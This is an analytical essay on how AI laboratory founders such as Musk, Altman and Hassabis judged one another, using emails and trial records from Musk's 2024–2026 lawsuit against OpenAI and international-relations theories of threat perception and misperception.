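# How AI laboratory founders judged their rivals, and whether personal fear sped up the race

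## The founders, their laboratories and the records they left

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Many of their founders know one another, and some have described the danger of AGI as a particular rival building it first. In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, helped launch OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. When his co-founder Greg Brockman asked him how much to pay new researchers, Musk told him in an email of 22 February 2016 to offer more. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote, referring to the London laboratory that Google had bought two years earlier. If DeepMind won, he added, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

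Fear was not the only reason to raise the offers. Brockman had reported that Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and that Google was paying another $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. OpenAI was offering newcomers a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Any young laboratory hiring in that market would have had to pay more, whatever its founders thought of DeepMind. The email therefore does not show how much of the extra spending came from Musk's dread of one rival and how much from the going rate for talent. It is similarly unclear whether, in the later history of these companies, the founders' judgements of one another made the competition faster or riskier than it would have been anyway.

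Researchers use the term race dynamics for pressure on developers to move faster or take more risk because others may get there first. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, reasoned this way when he first proposed the laboratory to Musk on 25 May 2015. He had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", though a person who believes this in good faith can still add a competitor to the race.

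In their March 2019 draft announcement of OpenAI's for-profit arm, the founders said they were willing to merge with an organisation that shared their values "to avoid a competitive race which would make it hard to prioritize safety". But they had no agreed test for when AGI had been reached. OpenAI's draft charter of April 2018 defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically-valuable creative work", which no one can measure directly, so two founders could look at the same laboratory and differ widely on how close it was.

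### People and companies

Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy who later designed video games and earned a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He stayed in charge after its sale to Google, which gave him money and computing power that few independent laboratories could match.

Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher who left Google to join. Musk put in $38 million over the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* recounts that the founders presented the laboratory as an alternative to DeepMind because they feared that a single technology giant would monopolise the most powerful AI. Musk also had a personal quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page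 over AI.

By 2017 the OpenAI group had realised that computing would cost them billions of dollars, according to the company's own timeline of its dispute with Musk (OpenAI, 2024). They spent the summer and autumn negotiating over a for-profit company. Altman and Musk each wanted to be chief executive, the talks broke down over control, and Musk left the board the following February. OpenAI then raised money through what it called a capped-profit arm, and Microsoft began investing the same year. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

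Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, joined OpenAI in 2016 and rose to lead its research. He left at the end of 2020 after a split with Altman. He then founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. Musk returned to the field with xAI a few months after OpenAI's ChatGPT made chatbots a mass product.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind |
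| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| December 2015 | Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others launch OpenAI |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit arm |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Musk starts xAI |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days |
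| August 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court |
| May 2026 | The court rejects Musk's claims as too late |

### Emails, exhibits, testimony and biographies

Outsiders can read what these people wrote to one another mainly because Musk sued. OpenAI posted emails on its website in March and December 2024, and Musk's lawyers filed others with the federal court in Oakland, California, that autumn. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the trial in April and May 2026 brought out hundreds of pieces of evidence. Brockman's personal journal was among them.

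Emails from the time are the strongest evidence of what the founders believed, because the founders wrote them without knowing which laboratory would lead or that a jury would one day read them. But they also wanted things from each other. Musk mentioned his mental stress while urging Brockman to spend more on recruits, and an employer who wants his staff to act urgently has a reason to make the competition sound formidable.

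The selection is also partisan. OpenAI published its December 2024 batch in reply to one of Musk's legal filings, under the title "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit". The company arranged the emails under its own headings, including one stating that Musk "demanded majority equity, absolute control", and told him he "should be competing in the marketplace rather than the courtroom". Every email in the batch may be genuine and the picture still lopsided, because OpenAI had no reason to post messages that hurt its case. The messages Musk's lawyers filed have the same limitation.

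Some of the records are redacted, and some of the redactions may only protect privacy. On 26 December 2018 Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that "humanity's future is in the hands of" a party whose name is redacted in the copy OpenAI posted. The name could show whether Musk feared a company or a man. In January 2016 a correspondent congratulated Musk on a rocket landing and warned him that releasing AI research openly "may increase the risk to the world". The signature is blacked out, so readers cannot tell whether a friend was advising him or a competitor was complaining. The visible text also varies slightly between copies. A reader who compared two copies of a September 2017 email from Sutskever found "given the non-solicit agreement" in the court's version and "even the non-solicit agreement" in OpenAI's.

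Some of the record is second-hand. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk on 22 September 2017 that Altman had "lost a lot of trust" in Brockman and Sutskever. The quoted words are hers rather than Altman's. She later took Musk's side in court, and Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* lists her among the plaintiffs.

The largest gap in the records concerns DeepMind. Neither it nor Google was a party to the case, so Hassabis and his colleagues appear mostly as their competitors described them. Two hours before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at the new laboratory "massive counteroffers" in order "to try to kill it". He may have been right, but he was repeating a rumour, and the emails that the two sides released in 2024 contain nothing from DeepMind to check it against. Anthropic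 was not a party either, although the trial confirmed that OpenAI met with it to discuss a merger during Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, as Axios reported.

Unlike emails, testimony at the trial was subject to cross-examination, but witnesses were describing events up to eleven years old, with fortunes at stake. Brockman disclosed that his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The company was worth $852 billion and was moving towards a public share sale. Musk, who owned the competitor xAI, wanted the court to remove Altman and redirect as much as $150 billion to charity. Musk accused Altman of abandoning a promise to humanity for money, and Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit xAI.

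Some of the testimony can be checked against old emails. Altman told the jurors that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". His 2015 messages partly support this. He proposed a launch statement that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". But in May the competitor he named was a company, Google, and in June he suggested that a group of five, including himself and Musk, should decide hard cases about how to use the technology. None of this contradicts his testimony, but the emphasis on a single person fits his later fight with Musk at least as well as it fits what he wrote in 2015.

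No document has settled these points. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun" text, message or contract had appeared, and the judge said the case came down to whom the jurors would believe.

Biographers of Musk, Altman and Hassabis have filled some of the gaps in the record, especially DeepMind's, by interviewing the founders and the people around them. Interviews can recover conversations that nobody wrote down. But interviewees speak with hindsight, naturally want to look good, and can misremember dates. For example, Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel with Page to 2013, while a New York Times account dates it to 2015. A biographer's scene that relies on one participant's memory is best read as that participant's version.

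### What the May 2026 verdict decided

The court's decision of 18 May 2026 concerned dates. Musk had sued on 26 claims. Fortune (2026) reported that just before trial he dropped the fraud claims and went ahead with two others: that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning OpenAI towards profit, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. A fraud claim depends on what the accused knew and intended, so dropping those claims removed the most direct inquiry into Altman's state of mind before the jury heard the case.

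According to FindLaw, the law gave Musk three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over the enrichment. Nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had missed both deadlines. Musk maintained that he had discovered the broken promise only in 2022, when he learned that investors were valuing OpenAI at $20 billion. He texted Altman that October to call it "a bait and switch". OpenAI's lawyers offered evidence that he had known by 2021. An email that was already public also supports their case. In March 2019, when the capped-profit arm became news, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm of OpenAI". The email shows that Musk was following the change as it happened, but not that he knew the for-profit arm had overtaken the charity, which was his complaint.

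Once the jurors had ticked "yes" on the two time limits, the verdict form directed them to skip the remaining questions, according to Chakraborty. They never considered whether Altman and Brockman had broken a trust, whether Microsoft had helped them, or whether OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands" applied. That rule can bar a claimant who has behaved badly in the same matter. The defence concerned rivalry directly, since OpenAI argued that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to create a competing AI business, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes.

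The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. She did not endorse either man's account of the other in her ruling. Axios concluded from the testimony and documents that power struggles had consumed OpenAI's leaders, but the court made no such finding.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge had suggested he would struggle there because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact. It is unclear whether he filed the appeal. The Decoder's headline, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), suggests that he had, but the article reports only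 the announcement. As late as 26 November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on Reuters, recounted the May defeat without mentioning an appeal.

Two other cases are easy to confuse with this one. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reported that in August 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to revive a suit accusing OpenAI of poaching engineers to obtain trade secrets. In March 2027 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear a claim by two of Musk's companies that OpenAI conspired with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled its part in September 2026.

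## What makes a perceived threat personal

When Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him mental stress, he might have been afraid of the company, of Hassabis, or of what anybody would do with so much power. These fears call for different remedies. A board can replace a person and a government can break up a company, but neither step helps much if anyone with that power would be dangerous.

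Personalised threat perception means locating a danger in the character or aims of a named individual. The object of threat is whatever the speaker says the danger is, so it may also be a firm, a state or concentrated power in general. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the speaker would be less alarmed if someone equally able but of different character took over the rival's job, with the same money, staff, computers and legal powers. If so, the fear was at least partly personal; otherwise, the rival's name was shorthand for something else.

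The replacement has to be equally able because people also fear skill. *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (Byman and Pollack, 2001) recounts the Duke of Wellington's remark that Napoleon's presence on a battlefield was worth 40,000 men. An enemy general would have preferred to face almost any other French commander, however warlike, simply because that commander would have been less able.

Nobody can swap the rival for someone else to see whether the fear remains, so the evidence is indirect. The remedy a speaker proposes is a good clue, because someone who fears a particular man usually wants him removed or slowed down, while someone who fears a position wants limits on whoever holds it. Another clue is whether the alarm rose or fell when a rival organisation changed its leader. Fear is often only partly personal, and how personal it is does not settle whether it was justified.

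### Firms, states, concentrated power and dislike

Altman's first proposal to Musk, in May 2015, named only Google, which would have been just as rich under a different chief executive. Musk later gave a more personal account of why OpenAI exists. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he used to stay at Larry Page's house and talk with him about AI safety late into the night, and that Page did not seem to take it seriously enough. Musk would not have had this reason if someone more cautious had been in Page's place. But he was speaking years after the friendship ended, and people often remember a decision as more personal than it was.

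Fear of a state can be just as impersonal. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about China's plans for AI and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He named no official, and nothing in the sentence depends on who governs China.

Someone who fears concentrated power should object to it even when they or their allies hold it. In April 2016 Musk drafted a comment for the New York Times saying that AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". Taken literally, this rules out control by Musk as much as by Hassabis. If a founder says such things but objects only when a rival is in control, his fear is more personal than he admits.

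Someone who dislikes a rival without fearing them can sound much like someone who feels personally threatened. In December 2018 Musk compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. He called Blue Origin "hopelessly behind SpaceX" and blamed Bezos's ego for his failure to notice. Musk thought little of Bezos, but he did not see someone so far behind as a danger. Dislike may still make people compete harder, an effect psychologists have studied in experiments on rivalry, but it does not require believing that the rival would do harm by winning.

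Sometimes it is unclear whom a founder fears. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, summarises Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles* and describes Amodei as a man who believes he is building the bomb and must get there "before the reckless do". VandeHei adds that the reckless might be China or Altman, whom Amodei deeply distrusts. The phrase is VandeHei's own, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks. The replacement test would separate the two readings, because a fear of Altman would fade if someone Amodei trusted took over OpenAI, while a fear of China would remain.

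According to VandeHei, Amodei has also likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped persuade the United States to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did. That sounds like fear of a state, although Byman and Pollack would attribute much of the danger from Nazi Germany to Hitler himself.

### The case for structure and the case for leaders

Whether it is reasonable to fear a person depends partly on how much one person can influence events. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, thought individuals usually had little influence. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he divided explanations of war into those based on individuals, those based on how states are organised internally, and those based on the international system, and he preferred the last kind, which emphasises that no authority stands above the states.

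Byman and Pollack summarise Waltz's reasons in order to dispute them. Waltz argued that human nature is constant, so it cannot explain why Europe was at peace in 1910 and went to war in 1914. He also thought that a useful theory should have few variables, and leaders' personalities would add a great many. Scholars who follow him add that a state's particular intentions matter little, because every state wants security first and none can be sure what the others will do later, so even a peaceful state has to arm.

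This reasoning fits AI laboratories fairly well. In 2015 no authority could have held Google and OpenAI to a promise to go slowly. A more trusted head of DeepMind would still have had Google's money and a reason to use it, and his successor could have dropped any assurance he gave. A follower of Waltz would therefore say that founders who blamed one another were wrongly attributing to individuals a threat that came from their situation.

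Byman and Pollack reply that people vary widely in greed, caution and ambition, so human nature is not constant in the way that matters. They prefer a complicated theory that predicts well to a simple one that does not, and they point out that Waltz himself later ranked explanatory power above simplicity. They also think intentions matter, because states that are content with the status quo behave differently from states that want more, and a leader can turn one kind into the other.

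Byman and Pollack's case of Germany comes closest to a real replacement test. From 1871, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck kept the peace with defensive alliances and presented Germany as satisfied with what it had. After Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed him in 1890, Germany ended its alliance with Russia, backed Austria in the Balkans and built a fleet that pushed Britain towards France and Russia. German society, bureaucracy and trade had hardly changed. But German power had been growing throughout, and Byman and Pollack concede that even Bismarck might have struggled to prevent a hostile coalition by the turn of the century.

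The dictators Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Hafiz al-Asad of Syria were in similar positions. Both came from minority groups, ruled fairly weak states and feared being overthrown. When Soviet power collapsed, both expected more pressure from the United States and Israel. Saddam invaded Kuwait, while Asad joined the American-led coalition against him.

Hitler is their clearest example of a leader who went further than his country wanted. Most Germans wanted to revise the Treaty of Versailles, but few would have risked another major war to do it. When Hitler mobilised against Czechoslovakia in September 1938, crowds in Berlin turned their backs on the troops marching past. His senior commanders opposed the attack on France in 1940, and his generals unanimously opposed attacking the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting.

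In two of the cases, governments made removing one man a war aim. The powers fighting France broke with centuries of tradition by setting out to remove Napoleon, and they succeeded. Iran had recovered its lost territory by 1982, but Ayatollah Khomeini fought on for six more years to try to overthrow Saddam. He failed, and hundreds of thousands of people died. Saddam may have been as dangerous as Khomeini believed, so a well-founded fear of one person can still make a conflict much worse.

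Byman and Pollack chose "easy" cases, in which the leader's influence was obvious, because they wanted to generate hypotheses rather than test them. The cases show that leaders can matter but not how often they do. The two acknowledge that historians may have overlooked aggressive leaders who never went to war.

One of their hypotheses is that a leader's personality matters more when power is concentrated in that leader's hands. Another is that individuals matter more when circumstances are changing quickly. A young laboratory run by its founders met both conditions better than Google did. Hassabis worked at a large company with its own managers and shareholders, so replacing him might have changed less than replacing Musk or Altman at OpenAI.

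### What leaders learn from meeting each other

Even where a leader's character matters, rivals may misread it. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines how governments judge an adversary's intentions, drawing on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. It compares political leaders with their intelligence services in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States facing the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

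Some theories predict that observers will watch an adversary's military strength. Others predict that they will watch for actions a bluffing government would be unwilling to take, such as withdrawing troops. Yarhi-Milo found that the intelligence services mostly counted weapons. The politicians considered some actions like troop withdrawals but disagreed about which ones meant anything. They also relied heavily on what she calls vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side.

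Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wrote to his sister in September 1938 that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of his ministers were sceptical because Hitler had broken promises before. Six months later Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia.

Britain's military chiefs, who were counting German forces, did not do much better at first. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin correctly predicted war in the autumn of 1939.

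Carter thought he had reached a personal understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at a summit in June 1979. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, he took Brezhnev's justification as an insult to his intelligence and concluded that the Soviets were bent on expansion. Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, thought the invasion was an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. American intelligence analysts continued to infer Soviet intentions from the balance of military power.

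Reagan held four summits with Mikhail Gorbachev and came to call him a friend. He also cited the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan as a reason for thinking that Soviet aims had changed. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who had less contact with the Soviet leaders, was never convinced. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, an American intelligence estimate still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

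Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which judgements were correct, but she calls reliance on personal impressions "extremely risky". Chamberlain and Reagan both trusted their impressions of the leaders they negotiated with, Hitler and Gorbachev, and this turned out much better for Reagan. Her cases suggest that counting weapons is risky too, since American intelligence overestimated Soviet strategic forces in the 1980s.

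Hall and Yarhi-Milo, in *The Personal Touch* (2012), argue that leaders treat such impressions as credible evidence of sincerity. That doesn't make the impressions accurate, since a good liar can also seem sincere. Expert advice may not correct the error, because leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo.

The AI founders had plenty of vivid information about one another. Musk, for example, learned things about Page's outlook from their late-night conversations that he could not have learned by counting researchers or computers, but the conversations also left him with a strong impression that he was still citing years later. The founders had no intelligence service, so they and their colleagues counted their rivals' researchers and computers themselves.

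### Eleven messages and what their writers feared

The table below applies these distinctions to eleven founding-era messages. For each, it gives the object of threat and whether the writer worried about a rival's intentions (what it wanted) or capabilities (what it could do). The codes follow the writer's words as closely as possible, so a message that names DeepMind counts as fear of a firm unless something in it indicates a different object.

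| Date | Writer | Concern | Object of threat | Intentions or capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman | Google might develop AI first | Firm | Neither stated |
| 22 November 2015 | Musk | $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside Google's or Facebook's spending | Firm | Capabilities |
| 11 December 2015 | Altman | DeepMind plans counteroffers to kill OpenAI | Firm | Intentions |
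| 19 February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind's chance of success is rising, given its resources | Firm | Capabilities |
| 22 February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind's progress and its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" | Firm (disputable) | Both |
| 27 April 2016 | Musk | One company or person might control AI | Concentrated power | Neither stated |
| 21 July 2017 | Musk | China will try to obtain OpenAI's work | State | Intentions |
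| 20 September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman | Hassabis or Musk could become a dictator through AGI | Concentrated power (disputable) | Intentions |
| 31 January 2018 | Musk | OpenAI is certain to fail relative to Google | Firm | Capabilities |
| February 2018 | Zilis | Hassabis needs slowing down | Person (disputable) | Capabilities |
| 26 December 2018 | Musk | OpenAI has no chance of mattering beside DeepMind and Google | Firm (disputable) | Capabilities |

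The totals are as follows. The last column shows what happens if every message that might be about a person counts as one.

| Object of threat | Intentions | Capabilities | Both | Neither stated | Total | Total on the most personal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Concentrated power | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| State | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Person | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
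| All | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 11 |

The figure for firms is higher on either reading, but the figure for persons is very uncertain. In February 2016 Musk may have meant Hassabis's mind, a machine's, or a way of thinking at DeepMind. He wrote "their" philosophy, which suggests he meant the company. The redacted name in his December 2018 email could be a man's or a company's. Zilis's proposal to slow Hassabis is the only message that clearly targets a person, and even she may have used his name to mean his laboratory, in which case the figure for persons falls to zero. One could also code her message under intentions, since people seldom try to slow someone whose aims they trust.

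The September 2017 email is the hardest to classify. Sutskever and Brockman named two men, but they wanted a structure in which nobody could become a dictator, which suggests that they feared the position more than either man. They also told Musk that he was worried about "Demis", although his own emails had said "DeepMind". If they understood him correctly, he may have been thinking of the founder when he named the company, in which case coding his emails by their literal wording would understate how personal his fear was.

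Two of the messages coded as fear of a firm may not belong in the table. In November 2015 Musk worried about how OpenAI would look beside richer companies, and in December Altman worried about losing staff. Both are ordinary business problems, and neither man mentioned any danger to the world in those messages.

The writers had different evidence for the two kinds of worry. For worries about capabilities, they usually cited something they could count or estimate. Musk's message of 31 January 2018 came less than an hour after Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's head of AI, sent him figures on submissions to a leading research conference. Google had 83, and four top American universities had between 20 and 30 each.

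The founders had less evidence when they wrote about intentions. Altman passed on a report that DeepMind's recruiters were "literally cornering people" at a conference, and Musk reacted to a newspaper article. Sutskever and Brockman had at least watched Musk negotiate for weeks. Yarhi-Milo found a similar difference between intelligence services, which relied on counting, and politicians, who relied on impressions. The same few founders did both, though eleven messages are too few to establish a pattern.

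The totals also cannot show how often the founders thought about one another in personal terms. The opposing sides in a lawsuit chose which emails to release, and the eleven emails here were picked from those because each expresses some worry about a competitor or about who would control AI. Musk wrote seven of them. A reliable count would need the full correspondence, including DeepMind's, and at least two people coding it separately to see how often they agreed.

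It is hard to say whether the selection makes personal fears look too common or too rare. Lawyers like to show a jury vivid remarks about named people, which would make such fears look too common. But people tend to be careful about what they write down. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would "prefer not to put" his thoughts on fundraising and hardware in an email, and suggested discussing them in person. If the founders were equally careful about their suspicions of one another, the most personal remarks never reached the archive.

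## Misperception, and how well founders judged rivals' capabilities

The founders usually had figures to cite when they judged what a rival could do, and some of those judgements can now be checked. On 31 January 2018 Musk told his OpenAI colleagues that they were certain to fail relative to Google. Less than five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Musk had clearly misjudged something. He might have overrated Google, underrated OpenAI, or failed to foresee how much money other companies would provide.

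### What counts as a misperception

A misperception is a gap between what a decision-maker believed about a rival and what was true, or what the evidence then supported. Political scientists disagree about how much the word should cover. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) uses it broadly, to include wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgements of how others will react to a policy. Jack Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) uses a narrower definition that leaves out wrong expectations about the future. Levy divides the remaining errors into those about the capabilities and those about the intentions of an adversary or of a third party that might join in.

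A founder who thought Google had 100,000 processors when it had 10,000 would have misperceived Google under either definition. If he knew the right number but wrongly predicted that Google would win, his error would be a misperception only under Jervis's definition.

A belief can also be false but reasonable, or true but poorly supported. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, correctly concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the status quo. But Jervis doubts that he had more evidence or reasoned better than the military officials who disagreed with him. Vansittart's own explanation was that he "knew the Germans better".

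According to a 2021 summary of his article, Levy judges misperception mainly by whether a belief was correct. But he counts a wrong estimate of capabilities as a misperception only if leaders ignored the uncertainty, let psychological or institutional pressures distort the estimate, or were so wrong that bad luck cannot explain the error.

Military capabilities are easier to check than intentions, because a war eventually shows which army was stronger. AI laboratories have no equivalent test. The closest is probably a successful product, but a product's success depends on marketing and timing as well as research.

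### Why people misjudge their rivals

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) proposed fourteen hypotheses about how governments misread one another. The best supported is that people fit new information to what they already believe. In an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, people took longer to recognise playing cards with the wrong colours, such as black diamonds, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards.

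Jervis gives the example of Bismarck. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War ended in 1871, most European statesmen wrongly thought he was planning more aggression, because his manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like his earlier preparations for war.

Jervis does not think it is always irrational to fit new evidence to existing beliefs. Nobody could function if they revised a well-supported theory after every awkward fact. Churchill was right about Hitler, but he was no more open-minded than Chamberlain. Both men interpreted each Nazi action to fit the view of Hitler they already held.

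People also tend to see a rival as more unified and deliberate than it is. In the late 1880s the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's were carrying out official policy, so both became more suspicious. In his 1976 book, which Domsalla summarises in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, Jervis attributes this error to a desire to fit unrelated events into one pattern. He thought observers rarely allow enough for accident, confusion and stupidity.

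Musk may have made this mistake when he wrote about "DeepMind/Google" as one competitor. Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, which shared computers with DeepMind. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever reported that DeepMind had rented 5,000 processors from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go program. He had also heard that Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's quotas. If so, treating the two laboratories as one overstated what either could do by itself.

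The third mechanism is that people overrate their own importance in a rival's plans. Jervis takes his example from the historian George Kennan. American representatives in revolutionary Russia protested several of the new Bolshevik government's actions, and when the government changed its position, they thought they had persuaded it. People make a similar mistake when they assume that a rival's harmful action was aimed at them.

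Altman's warning in December 2015 that DeepMind would make counteroffers "to try to kill" OpenAI could be an example. Google would have wanted to keep valuable researchers even if it had no regard for the new laboratory. But if Musk is right, Google's leaders did take the recruiting personally. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes his pre-trial testimony that Page, fellow Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis did everything they could to keep Sutskever. Musk said Page stopped speaking to him after Sutskever left.

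### Overestimating on purpose

Musk sometimes recommended overestimating rivals. In February 2016 he told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". According to PC Gamer, he told them to "always overestimate competitors" a few days after his email of 26 December 2018, and complained that they were doing the opposite.

Someone who knowingly adds a safety margin to an honest estimate has not misperceived anything. But his listeners may not know how much he has added, and he may come to believe the higher figure himself after repeating it often enough. Adding a margin also makes Musk's forecasts harder to score, because some of them may include one.

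The case for the rule depends on how much harm each of the two possible errors would do. Jervis argues that governments tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, but may not want to correct this tendency if trusting an enemy would do much more harm than suspecting a friend. The same reasoning applies to judgments about capabilities.

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is close to a breakthrough. Preparing costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* if the rival is close. The laboratory should prepare whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *p* is 10%, *C* is $10 million and *L* is $200 million, the expected loss from not preparing is $20 million, so preparing is worth it even though the rival is probably not close. If *L* is $50 million instead, the expected loss is $5 million and the laboratory should not prepare.

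Now suppose the laboratory follows Musk's rule and raises its estimate from 10% to 30%. If *L* is $200 million, it prepares with either estimate, so the added margin makes no difference. If *L* is $50 million, the expected loss appears to be $15 million, and the margin leads the laboratory to prepare when it should not.

The rule helps a laboratory that habitually underestimates its rivals. If its staff put the chance at 4% when the evidence supports 10%, they will calculate an expected loss of $8 million in the $200 million case and wrongly do nothing. Adding a margin to their estimate would correct this. Musk's rule is therefore prudent when being surprised would be very harmful and his colleagues are complacent, and he believed both were true. He also thought the future of humanity might be at stake. With a loss that large, almost any probability justifies preparing, and new evidence about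 the rival hardly affects the decision.

The calculation assumes that preparing would work, but a founder who overestimates a rival enough may decide that it would not and give up. Similarly, Levy writes that governments may become more conciliatory when they exaggerate an enemy's military strength.

It also assumes that the rival does not respond. Suppose two laboratories each have 100 researchers, and each tries to have 20% more than the other. The first hires until it has 120. The second then grows to 144, the first to 173, and the second to 207. Both know exactly how large the other is, yet they have roughly doubled their staff and neither is more than 20% ahead. Jervis makes this objection to worst-case planning between states in *Theories of International Relations*. Such planning is expensive, and it can threaten a rival that meant no harm and leave the state doing the planning less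 secure.

### Musk's forecasts in 2016

On 19 February 2016 Musk wrote that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He presumably meant AI as capable as a person. He thought the probability might not pass 50% in two or three years, but would probably pass 10%. It is unclear whether he meant the chance of success in a single year or the chance of success by then.

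DeepMind did not succeed by early 2019, but this does not show that Musk was wrong. If the total chance of success was 10%, there was a 90% chance that DeepMind would not succeed. Even with a 10% chance in each of three years, the chance of no success was 73%. As Jervis points out, one failure cannot refute someone who gave an event a 90% chance, and it is even weaker evidence against someone who gave it a 10% chance.

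Musk's reasoning is easier to check. He based the estimate on DeepMind's resources and said the remaining problems did not sound "super hard". Sutskever, who knew the research much better, disagreed the same morning. He replied that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He said those ideas came from top people and that large computer clusters were less important.

By mid-2017 Sutskever had moved much closer to Musk's view. He explained in June that a large cluster used to let Google run many experiments at once, but could not make a single big experiment run quickly. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment and make it 100 times larger, so a laboratory without a big cluster could no longer compete. Musk was therefore right to emphasise resources, but like Vansittart he may not have had good evidence for that view at the time.

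He was not the only optimist. In July 2017 Sutskever expected researchers to solve robotics completely within three years, which they did not.

Also in 2016, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding had been "extremely alarming", according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. In an email that year, quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, he wrote that DeepMind was "playing the Super Bowl and we are playing the Puppy Bowl". The Super Bowl is American football's championship game, and the Puppy Bowl is a television programme in which puppies play on a miniature field.

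This was a fair description of resources. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. OpenAI had 600. His figure for Google was a competitor's guess, but even if it was ten times too high, OpenAI was far behind. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015.

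Musk also warned that DeepMind would beat OpenAI badly unless OpenAI improved dramatically. No outcome could have refuted this warning, because if OpenAI had won, he could have said that it had improved.

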